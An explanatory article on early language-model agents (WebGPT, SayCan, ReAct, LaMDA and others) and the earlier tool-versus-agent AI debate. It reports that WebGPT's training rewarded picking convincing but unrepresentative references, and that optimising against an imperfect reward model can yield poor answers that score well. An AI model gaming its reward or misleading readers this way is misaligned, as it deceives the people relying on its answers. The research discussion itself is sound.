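# Language models wired to act before ChatGPT: WebGPT, SayCan, ReAct and related systems

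## What is the difference between a language model and an agent?

A language model is a neural network that learns, from large amounts of text, to predict what text comes next. In artificial intelligence research, an agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal and observes the results. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, produces a likely continuation of the text it is given, but this changes nothing else in the world until a person reads the output and acts on it. Between December 2021 and November 2022, several research groups built systems in which an ordinary computer program took the model's text as a command and carried it out, in a web browser, on a robot, in a simulated house or in a board game. All of them came before ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. They were also relevant to a debate, by then ten years old, about whether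 advanced AI would consist of tools that advise people or agents that act for them.

### How a predictor learns and what steers it

Someone on the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" asked why people had decided that certain words were "bad" and unfit for social settings. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) included this question in its tests of a version of GPT-3 that could search the web. The same question can serve as the example for all the methods below.

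Next-token prediction is the whole of a language model's original training. The model reads text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "People find swearing", the token "rude" should come out far more probable than "triangular". Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, a paper about a robot that a language model directs, write the probability of a whole text W as a product of such predictions:

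p(W) = p(w₀) × p(w₁ | w₀) × p(w₂ | w₀, w₁) × …

Here w₀ is the first piece of text, w₁ the second, and the bar means "given". To generate text, a program draws one token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again. A program can also use the probabilities to choose from a fixed list of phrases, by comparing how probable each one is as a continuation.

Prompting means steering a model with the text that comes before its output, without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. Given only the question about bad words, the model might produce an answer or another question, since web pages often list questions one after another. Adding "Answer:" after the question makes an answer much more likely.

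An exemplar is a worked example inside the prompt. If the prompt first shows a different question with a good answer, the most probable continuation of the bad-words question is an answer in the same form. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) used an exemplar with GPT-3 and with Codex, OpenAI's model for program code. They gave the models one household task with its steps written out, then the name of a new task such as "make breakfast", and the models continued with a list of steps.

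Fine-tuning continues the training on a narrower set of data, which changes the weights. Nakano and colleagues needed it because the ordinary text used to train the model didn't show the format of their browser's commands. They began with behaviour cloning, which is fine-tuning on records of what people did. People answered questions with the browser about 6,000 times, and the model learned to predict the command the person had issued at each point, just as it had earlier learned to predict prose. For the bad-words question, the commands were a search query and then a click on one of the results.

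Copying people is unlikely to produce answers much better than theirs, so the researchers also needed a measure of quality. People compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, with both answers in a pair responding to the same question. A second network, called a reward model, learned from most of these comparisons to score any answer. If two answers to the same question score r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%.

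Then, in reinforcement learning, the model browses and answers, the reward model scores the answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the choices behind high-scoring answers more probable. Nakano and colleagues subtracted a penalty whenever the model drifted away from its cloned version, because heavy optimisation against an imperfect score can produce poor answers that score well. Rejection sampling, or best-of-n, uses the same scores without further training, but takes more computation per answer. It generates 4, 16 or 64 answers to the question and keeps the one with the highest score.

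### The action loop

None of these methods makes a model act. Whatever its training, its output is text, and something else has to turn the text into a deed. That something is the wrapper, an ordinary program around the model. The cycle that it runs is the action loop: an observation goes into the prompt, the model produces output, the wrapper executes the output as an action, and the result becomes the next observation. In outline:

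```
context = instructions + task + first_observation
repeat until command is "finish" or no steps remain:
    command = language_model(context)
    observation = execute(command)
    context = context + command + observation
```

Only the third line needs the language model. In the fourth line, the wrapper matches the text against an action space, the fixed set of commands the system can carry out. WebGPT's action space had about ten commands, including running a search, following a link, finding a phrase on the page, quoting a passage, scrolling, going back and ending the session. Any other output counted as an invalid action, which used up a step but had no other effect.

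For the bad-words question, the model might first output "Search why are some words bad". The wrapper sends the query to Microsoft Bing and puts the page of results into the next prompt. The model then outputs commands to follow a link, scroll down and quote a passage, and the wrapper stores the quotation with the page's title and domain name. When the model outputs the command to end browsing, the wrapper puts the question and the stored quotations into a final prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. The answer Nakano and colleagues print for this question draws on pages from Vermont Public Radio, UVA Today and the language-teaching company Babbel.

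WebGPT departed from the fifth line. Each step began with a fresh prompt, and the only memory of earlier steps was a written summary that the wrapper supplied. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, give the more general form, in which the record accumulates. At step t the context is

c_t = (o₁, a₁, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t),

where each o is an observation and each a an action, and a policy π(a_t | c_t) gives the probability of each possible next action. The full record of an attempt is its trajectory.

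Like the formula for prediction, this one gives probabilities for the next item in a sequence, conditional on the items before it. Once observations and actions are text, a language model already has the form of a policy, which is why the wrapper can be so short. It may still be a poor policy, because its probabilities reflect which text would plausibly follow, whereas an agent needs the action that brings the goal nearer. The plausible text matches the useful action only to the extent that the training text, the exemplars or the fine-tuning data record people acting well.

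Some of the early systems ran only part of the loop. The household planners of 2022 wrote out their steps without any report of how the previous step had gone. In *Inner Monologue*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022) criticized both those planners and SayCan, the robot system of Ahn and colleagues, for planning as though each step would succeed. Their own system added feedback to the prompt as text, such as whether the last grasp had worked and which objects were in view. In SayCan, the robot's camera images did affect the choice of the next skill, through a separate estimate of what was feasible, but the language model received only the instruction and the list of steps so far. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether GPT-3 alone is an agent, because the answer depends on how much the whole system can do and how much feedback it receives on the results.

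### Tool AI and agent AI

The argument over tools and agents began well before these systems. In 2012 GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, decided not to recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Holden Karnofsky (2012) explained why in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. One of his objections was that the institute assumed a very capable AI would be an agent.

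Karnofsky's counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to change the settings or ignore the advice. In his account, both a tool and an agent first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, using an existing data set D. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, including the likely consequences of A and the alternatives, while an agent executes A. If programmers can separate the two steps, as they can in nearly all existing software, they can build a tool instead of an agent. He concluded that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work", where AGI means artificial general intelligence. This conclusion relied on an intuition, which he said he was unsure about, that intelligence by its nature involves considering and scoring actions before executing any of them.

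The distinction was about safety. In Karnofsky's view, a tool has no overarching aim and so no reason to deceive the person who reads its output, though it may still misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option highest. The lack of an aim set a tool apart from an "oracle", which people around the institute tended to imagine as a confined agent allowed only to answer questions.

Karnofsky also answered two objections relevant to later systems. Some people had argued that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would be unlikely to apply a theory of safe goals either, and that the remedy for such people was security. Others had pointed out that a tool may need more data, and that collecting data is itself a kind of action. He replied that a tool treats the data set D as fixed. It might have a small, predetermined set of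 safe actions for gathering more, such as calls to Google's API. Beyond that, it would recommend data collection to its operators, who could loosen the restrictions as experience allowed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute responded the same year in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, where he classed the proposal as a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle". A later forum discussion, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, summarized his view as being that tool AI was not trivial to build and not obviously the form that AGI should or would take. Another post, *Tools want to become agents*, argued that for almost any goal, the best plan a very capable tool could find would be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal.

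That last argument is easy to confuse with a 2016 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs". The "want" in the title is figurative. Gwern argues that the pressure to turn tools into agents comes from the people who build and use the systems, and from the way learning works. He makes two separate claims.

The economic claim is that agents are worth more than tools on any task whose value lies in getting something done. A tool's recommendation has to wait for a person, who is slow, costs money and can review only so many decisions in a day, while an agent with the same abilities can act immediately. Owners therefore gain by removing the person, and those who keep the person fall behind competitors who use agents.

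The claim about learning is that agents will also be better at inference, the work tools are supposed to specialise in. A method that learns which actions to take in the world can also learn which data to collect, which examples to study, how long to compute on a hard case, and when to consult a memory, a database or another program. A tool that leaves all these choices to others misses the gains from learning to make them. The forum discussion quotes Gwern's short version of the reason: "because all problems are reinforcement-learning problems".

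Either claim could be true without the other. If only the economic claim holds, a society could stay with tools and still get equally good advice, but action would be slower and more expensive. If the claim about learning also holds, the advice would be worse too, and the best available adviser would be an agent. The claim about learning poses a problem for Karnofsky's definition, because a tool with a fixed D cannot choose its own data.

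WebGPT falls between Gwern's and Karnofsky's positions. It picked its own sources, which is the sort of choice Gwern had in mind. But it had only a few commands, set in advance and used mainly to find and read pages, and its answer went to a person, so it came close to the exception Karnofsky had allowed. Changing "execute" to "display" in the fourth line of the pseudocode would make any of these systems a tool. Karnofsky was right that choosing an action can be separated from executing it. But anyone who has the tool can change the line back, and some commenters in the forum discussion later thought events were proving Gwern right.

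### The systems in order of date

Two other main systems are ACT-1 and Cicero. ACT-1 was built by Adept, a start-up formed by several former Google Brain researchers, as Clark (2022) reported in the newsletter *Import AI*. Adept described it as "a large-scale Transformer trained to use digital tools". A Transformer is the type of neural network behind all the language models discussed here. In a post of 14 September 2022, reproduced in *the near future of ai is action driven* (2022), Adept said that one typed sentence could replace ten or more clicks in Salesforce, a program for managing customer records. Meta's Cicero, described in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), combined a language model with planning and reinforcement learning algorithms to play Diplomacy, a seven-player strategy game in which the players negotiate in ordinary language.

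The table gives the date each system first became public. Among the models listed, PaLM was Google's largest language model of 2022, with 540 billion parameters (another name for weights). FLAN was an earlier Google model fine-tuned on written instructions, and InstructGPT was OpenAI's version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on human feedback.

| Date | System | Described by | Underlying model | What it could act on |
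|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | WebGPT | Nakano and colleagues | GPT-3, fine-tuned | A text-only web browser with Bing search |
| January 2022 | Zero-shot planners | Huang and colleagues | GPT-3 and Codex, prompted | VirtualHome, a simulated household |
| April 2022 | SayCan | Ahn and colleagues | FLAN at first; PaLM in the revision of August 2022 | The skills of a mobile one-armed robot in an office kitchen |
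| July 2022 | Inner Monologue | Huang and colleagues | InstructGPT at the tabletop, PaLM in the kitchen | Simulated and real tabletop robot arms; the SayCan kitchen robot |
| September 2022 | ACT-1 | Adept | Adept's own Transformer, trained to use software | The Chrome web browser, through an extension |
| October 2022 | ReAct | Yao and colleagues | PaLM, prompted; GPT-3 in additional tests | A Wikipedia search interface, a text-based household game (ALFWorld) and a simulated web shop (WebShop) |
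| November 2022 | Cicero | Bakhtin and colleagues | A language model joined to a separate planner | Games of Diplomacy: messages to other players and moves on the board |

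## How was a language model trained to use a web browser, and how good were its answers?

Nakano and colleagues designed WebGPT's browser so that people and a language model could use it for the same task. People saw an ordinary window with buttons and links, while the model received nearly the same information in plain text. The researchers could therefore train the model on records of people's browsing and compare its answers with those people wrote. OpenAI announced WebGPT as a prototype that copies how people research answers online.

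### One question in the browser

To show what the model reads at each step, Nakano and colleagues use a question about training crows to bring gifts. After four actions, the prompt looks roughly like this:

```
Question:      How can I train the crows in my neighborhood
               to bring me gifts?
Quotes:        one sentence from the blog "Outside My Window"
Past actions:  Search, Click, Quote, Back
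Title:         search results for the query
Text:          link 0, PetHelpful, with a short extract
               link 1, Outside My Window, with a short extract
Actions left:  96
Next action:
```

The model continues the text from the last line. So far it has searched, opened the blog, quoted a sentence about crows being among the few animals known to give gifts to humans, and gone back to the results. It could now open the PetHelpful page by writing the command for link 0, search again with different words, or stop.

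The model has no memory beyond this summary, so all it still has from the blog's page is the quoted sentence and the extract in the search results. If the page contained other useful advice, the model would have to take another action to retrieve it.

Between steps, the wrapper fetches each page, reduces it to text, numbers the links and replaces pictures with their written descriptions. It removes links to Reddit and Quora, where the model might find people's answers to copy, and blocks any page that shares ten consecutive words with the question. It accepts a quotation only if the words appear on the current page, which stops the model from inventing quotations but not from choosing misleading ones. The model can send queries and follow existing links but can't fill in forms, which is partly why the researchers thought its live access to the web carried little risk.

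Browsing ends when the model issues a command to stop, or reaches the limit on actions (100 in the main tests) or on the total length of its quotations. The model can also end the session without answering by marking the question as nonsense or controversial. Otherwise, if it has collected at least one quotation, it writes an answer with numbered citations.

The paper shows the model only partway through browsing for the crow question, but it prints a complete answer to the previous section's question about bad words. The model had collected five passages from three sites. In one passage, from Vermont Public Radio, the writer explains that the question has no single answer because each word has its own history, and the model's answer makes the same point in almost the same words. All of the answer's numbered citations are to that page, and none are to the passages from UVA Today and Babbel.

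### What each training method added

According to Nakano and colleagues, 56 contractors, most with at least an undergraduate degree, supplied the training data, and five of them produced about half of it. A demonstration took about 15 minutes on average and a comparison about 10, for a total of roughly 1,550 hours of demonstrations and 3,600 hours of comparisons. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5, a dataset drawn from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

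Contractors comparing two answers were told to read both with their references, rate how trustworthy the sources were, mark which claims had support, and then decide which answer was more useful overall. They did not have to do their own research. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Only the overall verdict was used in training, and it was noisy, since two contractors who judged the same pair agreed about 73% of the time.

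The researchers applied their four methods to GPT-3 models of 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. They first used behaviour cloning on the roughly 6,000 demonstrations to produce a model that could browse. To build the reward model, they removed the cloned model's last layer so that it produced one number for a whole answer instead of predicting the next token. They trained the reward model on about 16,000 comparisons and kept the other 5,500 for testing.

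Reinforcement learning also started from the cloned model. It used new questions, nine-tenths of them from ELI5 and the rest from a trivia dataset. After each browsing session, the model wrote 15 more answers from the same quotations, which roughly halved the amount of experience it needed to learn. The researchers tried this because writing the answer explained slightly more of the variation in scores than browsing did, although it took far fewer steps.

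Rejection sampling, the fourth method, improved answers more than reinforcement learning did. When people compared answers from the largest models, they preferred the cloned model's best of 64 attempts, as scored by the reward model, to a single attempt 68% of the time. They preferred the model trained with reinforcement learning to the cloned model only 58% of the time. Combining the two methods gave little beyond rejection sampling alone, so the researchers left reinforcement learning out of the models they put forward for evaluation, the best of which used cloning and rejection sampling.

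Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why filtering answers beat reinforcement learning, even though both relied on the same reward model, but they did not test these reasons separately. The web is unpredictable, and a model has to choose a link before it knows what the page contains. With 64 attempts at the crow question, it can visit many more sites, and the reward model scores the answers afterward. More attempts also use more computation, which may itself help. Reinforcement learning needs careful tuning, and it makes a model's output less varied, so 64 attempts by a model trained this way explore less.

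Another reason has to do with errors in the reward model. Most of its training data came from cloned models and from rejection sampling, so it may have judged such answers more reliably than those that reinforcement learning produced. Rejection sampling can still pick an answer that scores well by mistake. To allow for this when predicting the benefit of rejection sampling, the researchers used two reward models, trained on separate data:

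predicted score for n attempts = E[ R_val( the answer among A₁, …, A_n with the highest R_train ) ]

Here A₁ to A_n are the attempts at one question, R_train is the reward model that picks the winner, R_val is a second reward model that scores the winner, and E is the average over many sets of attempts. If R_train also scored the winner, the score would be too high, because the highest of 64 scores is likely to include an error that raised it. The prediction matched human preferences well up to 64 attempts. The researchers expected it to become too high at some larger number, because R_val also makes errors.

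For a given amount of computation, a moderate amount of rejection sampling was usually best. The efficient choices were 4 attempts for the smallest model, 16 for the middle one and 64 for the largest. Reinforcement learning remained useful when little computation was available at the time of answering. Its advantage first appeared larger than the 58% figure reflects, but much of the gap closed when the researchers tuned the cloned model more carefully.

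Collecting more demonstrations would have been a slow way to get the same improvement. Doubling their number raised the reward score by about 0.13 points, which corresponds to a preference of about 53%. At that rate, matching the 0.75 points gained from rejection sampling would take nearly six doublings, or more than 300,000 demonstrations. This rough extrapolation helps explain why a second kind of human data was worth collecting.

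### How good the answers were

In the main evaluation, contractors compared WebGPT's answers to questions not used in training with answers that the human demonstrators had written using the same browser. They preferred WebGPT's answers 56% of the time, with ties counted as half. Nakano and colleagues took this as evidence that feedback was essential, though they acknowledged that a model trained only to imitate might also win by being more consistent than the people it copied.

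WebGPT did even better against the highest-voted Reddit answers, winning 69% of comparisons. For this test, the researchers removed WebGPT's citations, hired new contractors and gave them only brief instructions, so their judgements would be closer to those of ordinary readers. The best earlier system, by Krishna and colleagues (2021), had won 23% of such comparisons, although it used much less computation than even the smallest WebGPT model.

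The researchers nevertheless put more weight on the 56%. Raters have difficulty checking facts without references, and when their instructions are brief, it is unclear what they are rewarding. WebGPT's style also differed from that of Reddit users, so raters could tell the answers apart even without citations. People on the forum want original, simple explanations, which WebGPT's answers were not meant to be, and many questions there receive only a few low-effort replies. The top Reddit answer to the question about bad words, for example, is two sentences recommending a podcast, while the human demonstrator wrote about obscenity law and the history of particular slurs, with three references.

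These are good reasons, but the comparison with the demonstrators also has weaknesses. Its raters used nearly the same criteria as the raters whose judgments had trained the reward model, and that model chose each WebGPT answer from 64 candidates by predicting which one raters would prefer, while the demonstrators wrote only one answer per question. The raters also judged whether the references supported each claim, which is not quite the same as judging whether the claim was true. Only raters in the Reddit comparison, who had brief instructions, were told to check doubtful claims with a search engine. The 56% therefore supports only the fairly narrow conclusion that, on questions of a familiar kind, raters slightly preferred a heavily filtered model's answers to one careful attempt by a contractor.

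TruthfulQA, a harder test, consists of short questions written so that people who hold a common misconception would answer them falsely. The largest WebGPT model gave true answers to 75% of the questions, and answers that were both true and informative to 54%. Both figures were better than GPT-3's and worse than people's. The second figure matters because a model can score well on truth by declining to answer. GPT-3 replied "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions when given a prompt that encouraged caution, whereas WebGPT almost always tried to answer. The researchers also cut WebGPT's answers to 50 tokens to suit the test, which accidentally left about 3% of them empty, and these counted as true but uninformative.

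Larger WebGPT models gave answers that were both truthful and informative more often than smaller ones did, but GPT-3 did not improve in this way with size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3 with an ordinary question-and-answer prompt replied that you will have seven years of bad luck, while WebGPT replied that you might cut yourself and annoy people.

The researchers also used a trivia dataset, TriviaQA, to test whether browsing helped with questions that have short factual answers. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to extract a short answer from what WebGPT had written, and it got 69.5% right, compared with 58.7% for GPT-3 fine-tuned in the same way without WebGPT's text. This version of WebGPT used only behaviour cloning, without rejection sampling. On questions where neither the question nor the answer had appeared in the training set, accuracy rose from 39.0% to 52.4%. This is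 perhaps the clearest sign that the browsing itself was useful, because the score depends on a fixed list of correct answers rather than on what raters find convincing.

### Bad sources and convincing references

WebGPT sometimes quoted highly unreliable sources. When a TruthfulQA question asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success, it answered that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought", while GPT-3 answered that it had no comment. Nakano and colleagues attributed the problem to the shift from ELI5 questions to TruthfulQA questions. Most people on ELI5 ask in good faith about how things work, and searching for their questions tends to return sensible pages, but searching for a superstition can return pages by people who believe it. The researchers suggested training on deliberately misleading questions and paying more attention to how raters judge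 sources.

The researchers distinguished this kind of error from hallucination, in which a model produces a plausible falsehood without any basis. WebGPT's false statements more often came from mistakes in paraphrasing or combining its sources. The researchers believed it hallucinated less than GPT-3 but did not test this directly, because raters found subtle hallucinations hard to spot.

WebGPT also usually accepted what a question assumed. The researchers tested this with ten conspiracy theories and ten common misconceptions, writing a sceptical, a neutral and a believing question about each. One believing question was why the government had faked the moon landing. Across the three model sizes, believing questions tended to get inaccurate answers more often than sceptical or neutral ones. However, all three models rejected the false beliefs more often than they endorsed them. This tendency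 was stronger in the larger models, and the wording of the question had no clear effect on it. The researchers called the evidence suggestive, as they had used only 60 questions.

The model could also fill gaps in a question with its own assumptions. Of 64 answers to "What does a wedding look like?", 20 mentioned America or Americans, and only 4 focused on another named culture. The model could describe a Vietnamese wedding when asked, but it seldom brought up such weddings on its own.

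The most serious problem is with the references, which were supposed to make the answers checkable. A rater sees only the passages the model selected. If one page supports a claim and five contradict it, an answer that quotes only the supporting page will look well supported, and the reward model will learn to prefer it. Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure encouraged models to pick references that raters would find convincing, even where these did not fairly represent the evidence. They saw an early sign of this in WebGPT's acceptance of false premises, and expected it to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions. They proposed debate as one remedy, with models searching for evidence both for and against a claim.

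Citations also make an answer look authoritative. People tend to rely too much on automated advice, and a reader may trust a cited answer more than its accuracy warrants. Readers can inspect the browsing record, which is an advantage over GPT-3 alone, but it helps only those who look at it.

### Other models that searched or called tools

At least four other systems of the time gave language models access to search engines or similar tools. They differed from WebGPT mostly in how much of the process the model controlled.

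In GopherCite, a DeepMind system, the model had no control over the search. The system sent each question unchanged to Google Search and gave the resulting pages to a model with 280 billion parameters (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*). The model wrote an answer together with a quotation, and a constraint on its output forced the quotation to match the page word for word. The system produced several answers from different pages and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

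Menick and colleagues prompted the model with a few examples, had people sort the results, and fine-tuned it on the good ones, instead of paying people to write demonstrations. Raters judged its answers plausible and supported for 80% of a selection of factual questions from Google users and 67% of a selection from ELI5. When the system declined to answer the third of the questions with the lowest reward scores, the figures for the rest rose to 90% and 80%. WebGPT had no comparable way to decline a question when its confidence was low. Tests on TruthfulQA showed that, as with WebGPT, a genuine quotation could support a false claim. Menick and colleagues also reported that their results agreed with WebGPT's on how reinforcement learning compares with supervised training when a reward model chooses among the answers.

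In July 2021, five months before WebGPT, Facebook AI Research described a dialogue model that wrote its own search queries. In *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation*, Komeili, Shuster and Weston (2021) trained one network to turn the conversation so far into a query and another to write a reply from the five pages that came back. The steps ran in a fixed order, so the model chose the words of the query but couldn't decide to search again or open a link.

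The training data came from 9,633 conversations in which one person could search the web and the other could not. People who searched used an average of 1.19 queries per turn, so a single search was usually enough. In tests with about 750 replies from each model, people judged 46.5% of the searching model's replies knowledgeable, compared with 38.6% for a similar model without search. They judged 5.3% of its replies factually wrong, compared with 7.1% for the other model. Some of the searching model's errors came from poor queries, as when it left the name of a music venue out of its query and found nothing about the venue. Others came from how it read the results. For example, it credited Bruno Mars with work on Cardi B's song "Bodak Yellow" because he had collaborated with her on other songs.

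In Google's *TALM* (Parisi, Zhao and Fiedel, 2022), a language model calls a tool by writing text. The model reads a task, writes an input for the tool and then produces a marker. When the wrapper program detects the marker, it calls the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model then writes its answer. The model chooses the tool's input but no further steps, because each task involves one call followed by one answer.

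TALM's more original part was a method for training with few demonstrations. Parisi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a small set of tool calls (150 for factual questions), then let it try up to 600 calls on each of many further questions with known answers. They added the attempts that ended in a correct answer to the training set and repeated the process. They described this as a special case of reinforcement learning in which the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. With this training, a 220-million-parameter model that could search did better on factual questions than a 3-billion-parameter model that could not. The search was easier than WebGPT's, however, because the index held only passages that answered some question in the dataset.

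Parisi and colleagues hoped that models would eventually call software that changes things, but the tools they tested only looked up text or did arithmetic. A later survey, *Augmented Language Models* (Mialon, Dessì and colleagues, 2023), lists acting as a separate category from reasoning and tool use.

Of the four, Google's LaMDA let the model decide the most. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) gave a dialogue model with up to 137 billion parameters a calculator, a translator and a search system. The model first drafts a reply. It then writes a line that begins with either "TS", for toolset, or "User", which determines whether the wrapper sends the rest of the line to the tools or to the person. After seeing the tools' results, the model writes another such line. It therefore chooses its next action, but only between another query and a reply. It doesn't choose among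 the tools, because every query goes to all three, and those that can't interpret it return nothing.

In one conversation, a researcher asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, and the model's draft claimed that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró, although Miró's career was nearly over by the time of her first solo exhibitions. The model queried the toolset for both names and found no support for the claim. It repeated the query, which returned the next result, and then replaced the claim with a remark about her work in Japanese flower arrangement and gave a link. A limit on queries, four in this case, kept it from searching forever.

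The model learned this from about 40,000 turns of dialogue in which people used the same tools to research and correct its statements. Known sources supported 73.2% of its replies that made claims about the world. Thoppilan and colleagues reported that crowdworkers still did much better when they could use the tools themselves.

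## How can a text predictor direct a robot?

WebGPT's commands and their results were both text, which suited a language model. A robot has cameras and motors instead, and it may be unable to carry out an instruction that reads sensibly. Research groups working on this problem in 2022 mostly prompted the language model without changing its weights. They therefore needed something outside the model to turn its text into steps that a particular robot could carry out in a particular room.

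### Plans for a simulated house

In January 2022, Huang and colleagues studied the planning part of the problem, which needs no robot. They called their models zero-shot planners because the models had no extra training for household tasks, though each prompt did contain an example. They used VirtualHome, a simulated household in which a character can perform 42 kinds of action, such as walking to an object, opening it or grabbing it. Crowdworkers had already written step-by-step programs for 292 household tasks. The researchers set aside 88 of these tasks for testing and took the examples for their prompts from the rest.

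Ten annotators judged whether plans written by GPT-3 and by people would complete their tasks. They said yes 78% of the time for GPT-3's plans and 70% of the time for the human-written programs. The comparison favours GPT-3, though, because the human writers could use only the actions that VirtualHome supports, while GPT-3's wording was unrestricted.

Because of the same freedom, the VirtualHome simulator could run only 8% of the plans. Some steps used wording that it had no match for, such as "microwave the chocolate milk", or the wrong verb, such as "open TV" for "switch on TV". A plan could also leave out a step that people take for granted, like opening the fridge before taking out the milk.

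To repair the plans, the researchers listed all 47,522 steps that VirtualHome permits and replaced each step GPT-3 wrote with a permitted one of similar meaning. A smaller language model converts every phrase into a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar lists. A program then picks the permitted step with the highest score:

score = similarity(written phrase, permitted step) + 0.3 × average log-probability of the written phrase

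GPT-3 can generate up to ten phrases for each step, and the log-probability term favours those to which the model assigns a higher probability. The program then adds the permitted step to the prompt in place of the original phrase, so that GPT-3 continues the plan from something the character can do. If nothing scores high enough, the plan ends. The researchers also matched the example in the prompt to the task, so the prompt for "Apply lotion" contained the steps for "Shave".

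After these changes most plans ran, but the annotators accepted fewer of them:

| Model | Plans the simulator could run | Plans judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, as written | 7.8% | 77.9% |
| GPT-3, mapped to permitted steps | 73.1% | 66.1% |
| Codex, as written | 18.1% | 64.9% |
| Codex, mapped to permitted steps | 78.6% | 54.9% |

Some of the loss came from the mapping, which dealt badly with steps that combined several actions, such as brushing teeth with a toothbrush and toothpaste. Some came from VirtualHome, because a plan stopped early when the simulator had no suitable action.

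Neither measure is very useful without the other. The largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's earlier model, wrote plans that ran 39% of the time, five times GPT-3's rate before mapping, but mostly by repeating the example's steps and ignoring the new task.

The planners never observed the house, and the researchers assumed that some other controller could carry out a step like "grab cup". In a real kitchen there may be no cup, or the robot may drop it.

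### How SayCan chooses a skill

Google's SayCan, from April 2022, starts from a list of skills that a real robot already has, each with a short description such as "find a sponge" or "pick up the sponge". Ahn and colleagues used the language model to score every description on the list as a continuation of the prompt, rather than letting it write a plan freely. The prompt is a dialogue in which a person asks how the robot would do something and the robot answers with numbered steps. Scoring rules out a reply like "You could try using a vacuum cleaner", which is reasonable advice after a spill but doesn't help a robot that has no vacuum cleaner.

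A likely next step may still be impossible at that moment, so SayCan multiplies the language model's score by an affordance, the estimated probability that the skill would succeed from the present state:

p(c_i | i, s, ℓ_π) ∝ p(c_π | s, ℓ_π) × p(ℓ_π | i)

Here i is the instruction, s is the state of the robot and its surroundings, π is a skill and ℓ_π is the skill's description. The left side is the probability that running the skill makes progress on the instruction. On the right, p(c_π | s, ℓ_π) is the affordance, and p(ℓ_π | i) is the language model's probability for the description, which stands in for the probability that the skill is useful. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", which is enough to rank the skills. The formula assumes that a skill that fails makes no progress.

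The robot runs the skill with the highest product, and the wrapper adds its description to the list of steps so far. Then the scoring starts again:

```
steps = []
repeat:
    for each skill:
        useful   = language_model(skill | instruction, steps)
        possible = affordance(skill | current state)
        score    = useful × possible
    best = skill with the highest score
    if best is "done": stop
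    run best on the robot
    add best to steps
```

Suppose someone says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" while the robot is across the room from the sponge. The figures below are invented to show the calculation:

| Skill | Language model | Affordance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pick up the sponge" | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| "find a sponge" | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| "go to the table" | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

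Picking up the sponge gets the highest score from the language model, but the robot can't reach the sponge. Going to the table has the highest affordance because it is easy, but it doesn't help. "Find a sponge" has the highest product of the two scores, so the robot does that. Once the robot is beside the sponge, the affordance of picking it up rises, and that skill should have the highest product in the next round. In the real test, the robot found a sponge, picked it up, brought it to the person and stopped.

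Because the language model scores wording, a misspelled skill name, or "a" where "an" belongs, could lower the score of the right action. Ahn and colleagues also found that if the prompt's examples mentioned one object, such as apples, too often, the scores for that object became unreliable.

The affordances were meant to come from reinforcement learning. If a robot receives a reward of 1 when it completes a skill and 0 when it doesn't, the reward it can expect from a given state equals its probability of success there. A value function, which is a network that learns to predict this expected reward, can therefore serve as the affordance. The researchers trained theirs mainly in simulation, on images altered to look more like the real kitchen.

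In the main tests, however, only picking up objects used a learned value function. Its raw output needed rescaling, so that 0.2 or less counted as impossible and 0.5 or more as certain, with 0.35 halfway between. The affordance for moving to a place depended on distance, on a scale of 100 metres, so every spot in a kitchen scored as easy to reach. The system already had the coordinates of every object, so "find a sponge" meant driving to a known position rather than searching. Putting something down always scored 1.0, on the assumption that the language model would suggest it only after a pick. The "done" option scored 0.1, so that the robot would stop if nothing else was feasible.

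Most of the work went into the robot's movements. People wearing virtual-reality equipment guided ten robots through 68,000 demonstrations over 11 months, and the researchers added 12,000 successful attempts the robots made on their own. Behaviour cloning on these records produced the picking skill. The language model, by contrast, needed a prompt with 17 examples. In a text-only simulation of 50 instructions, it produced the right plan 88% of the time with the examples and 10% of the time without them. Much of the improvement came from learning when to stop. Without the examples, the model found the right steps for about half the instructions but rarely ended with "done".

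### What happened in the kitchen

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan with PaLM on 101 instructions, both in a real office kitchen and in a mock kitchen where the robot had learned its skills. The tests used 15 objects and five locations. Three people judged whether each plan was right and, separately, whether the robot had carried out the instruction. Success on either measure required two of the three to agree. The last column of the table gives plan success when the language model's score alone chose each skill.

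| Instructions | Example | Mock kitchen: plan / execution | Real kitchen: plan / execution | Plan without affordances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single skill (15) | "Let go of the coke can" | 100% / 100% | 93% / 87% | 73% |
| Abstract noun (15) | "Bring me a fruit" | 67% / 47% | 60% / 40% | 53% |
| Abstract verb (15) | "Restock the rice chips on the far counter" | 100% / 93% | 93% / 73% | 87% |
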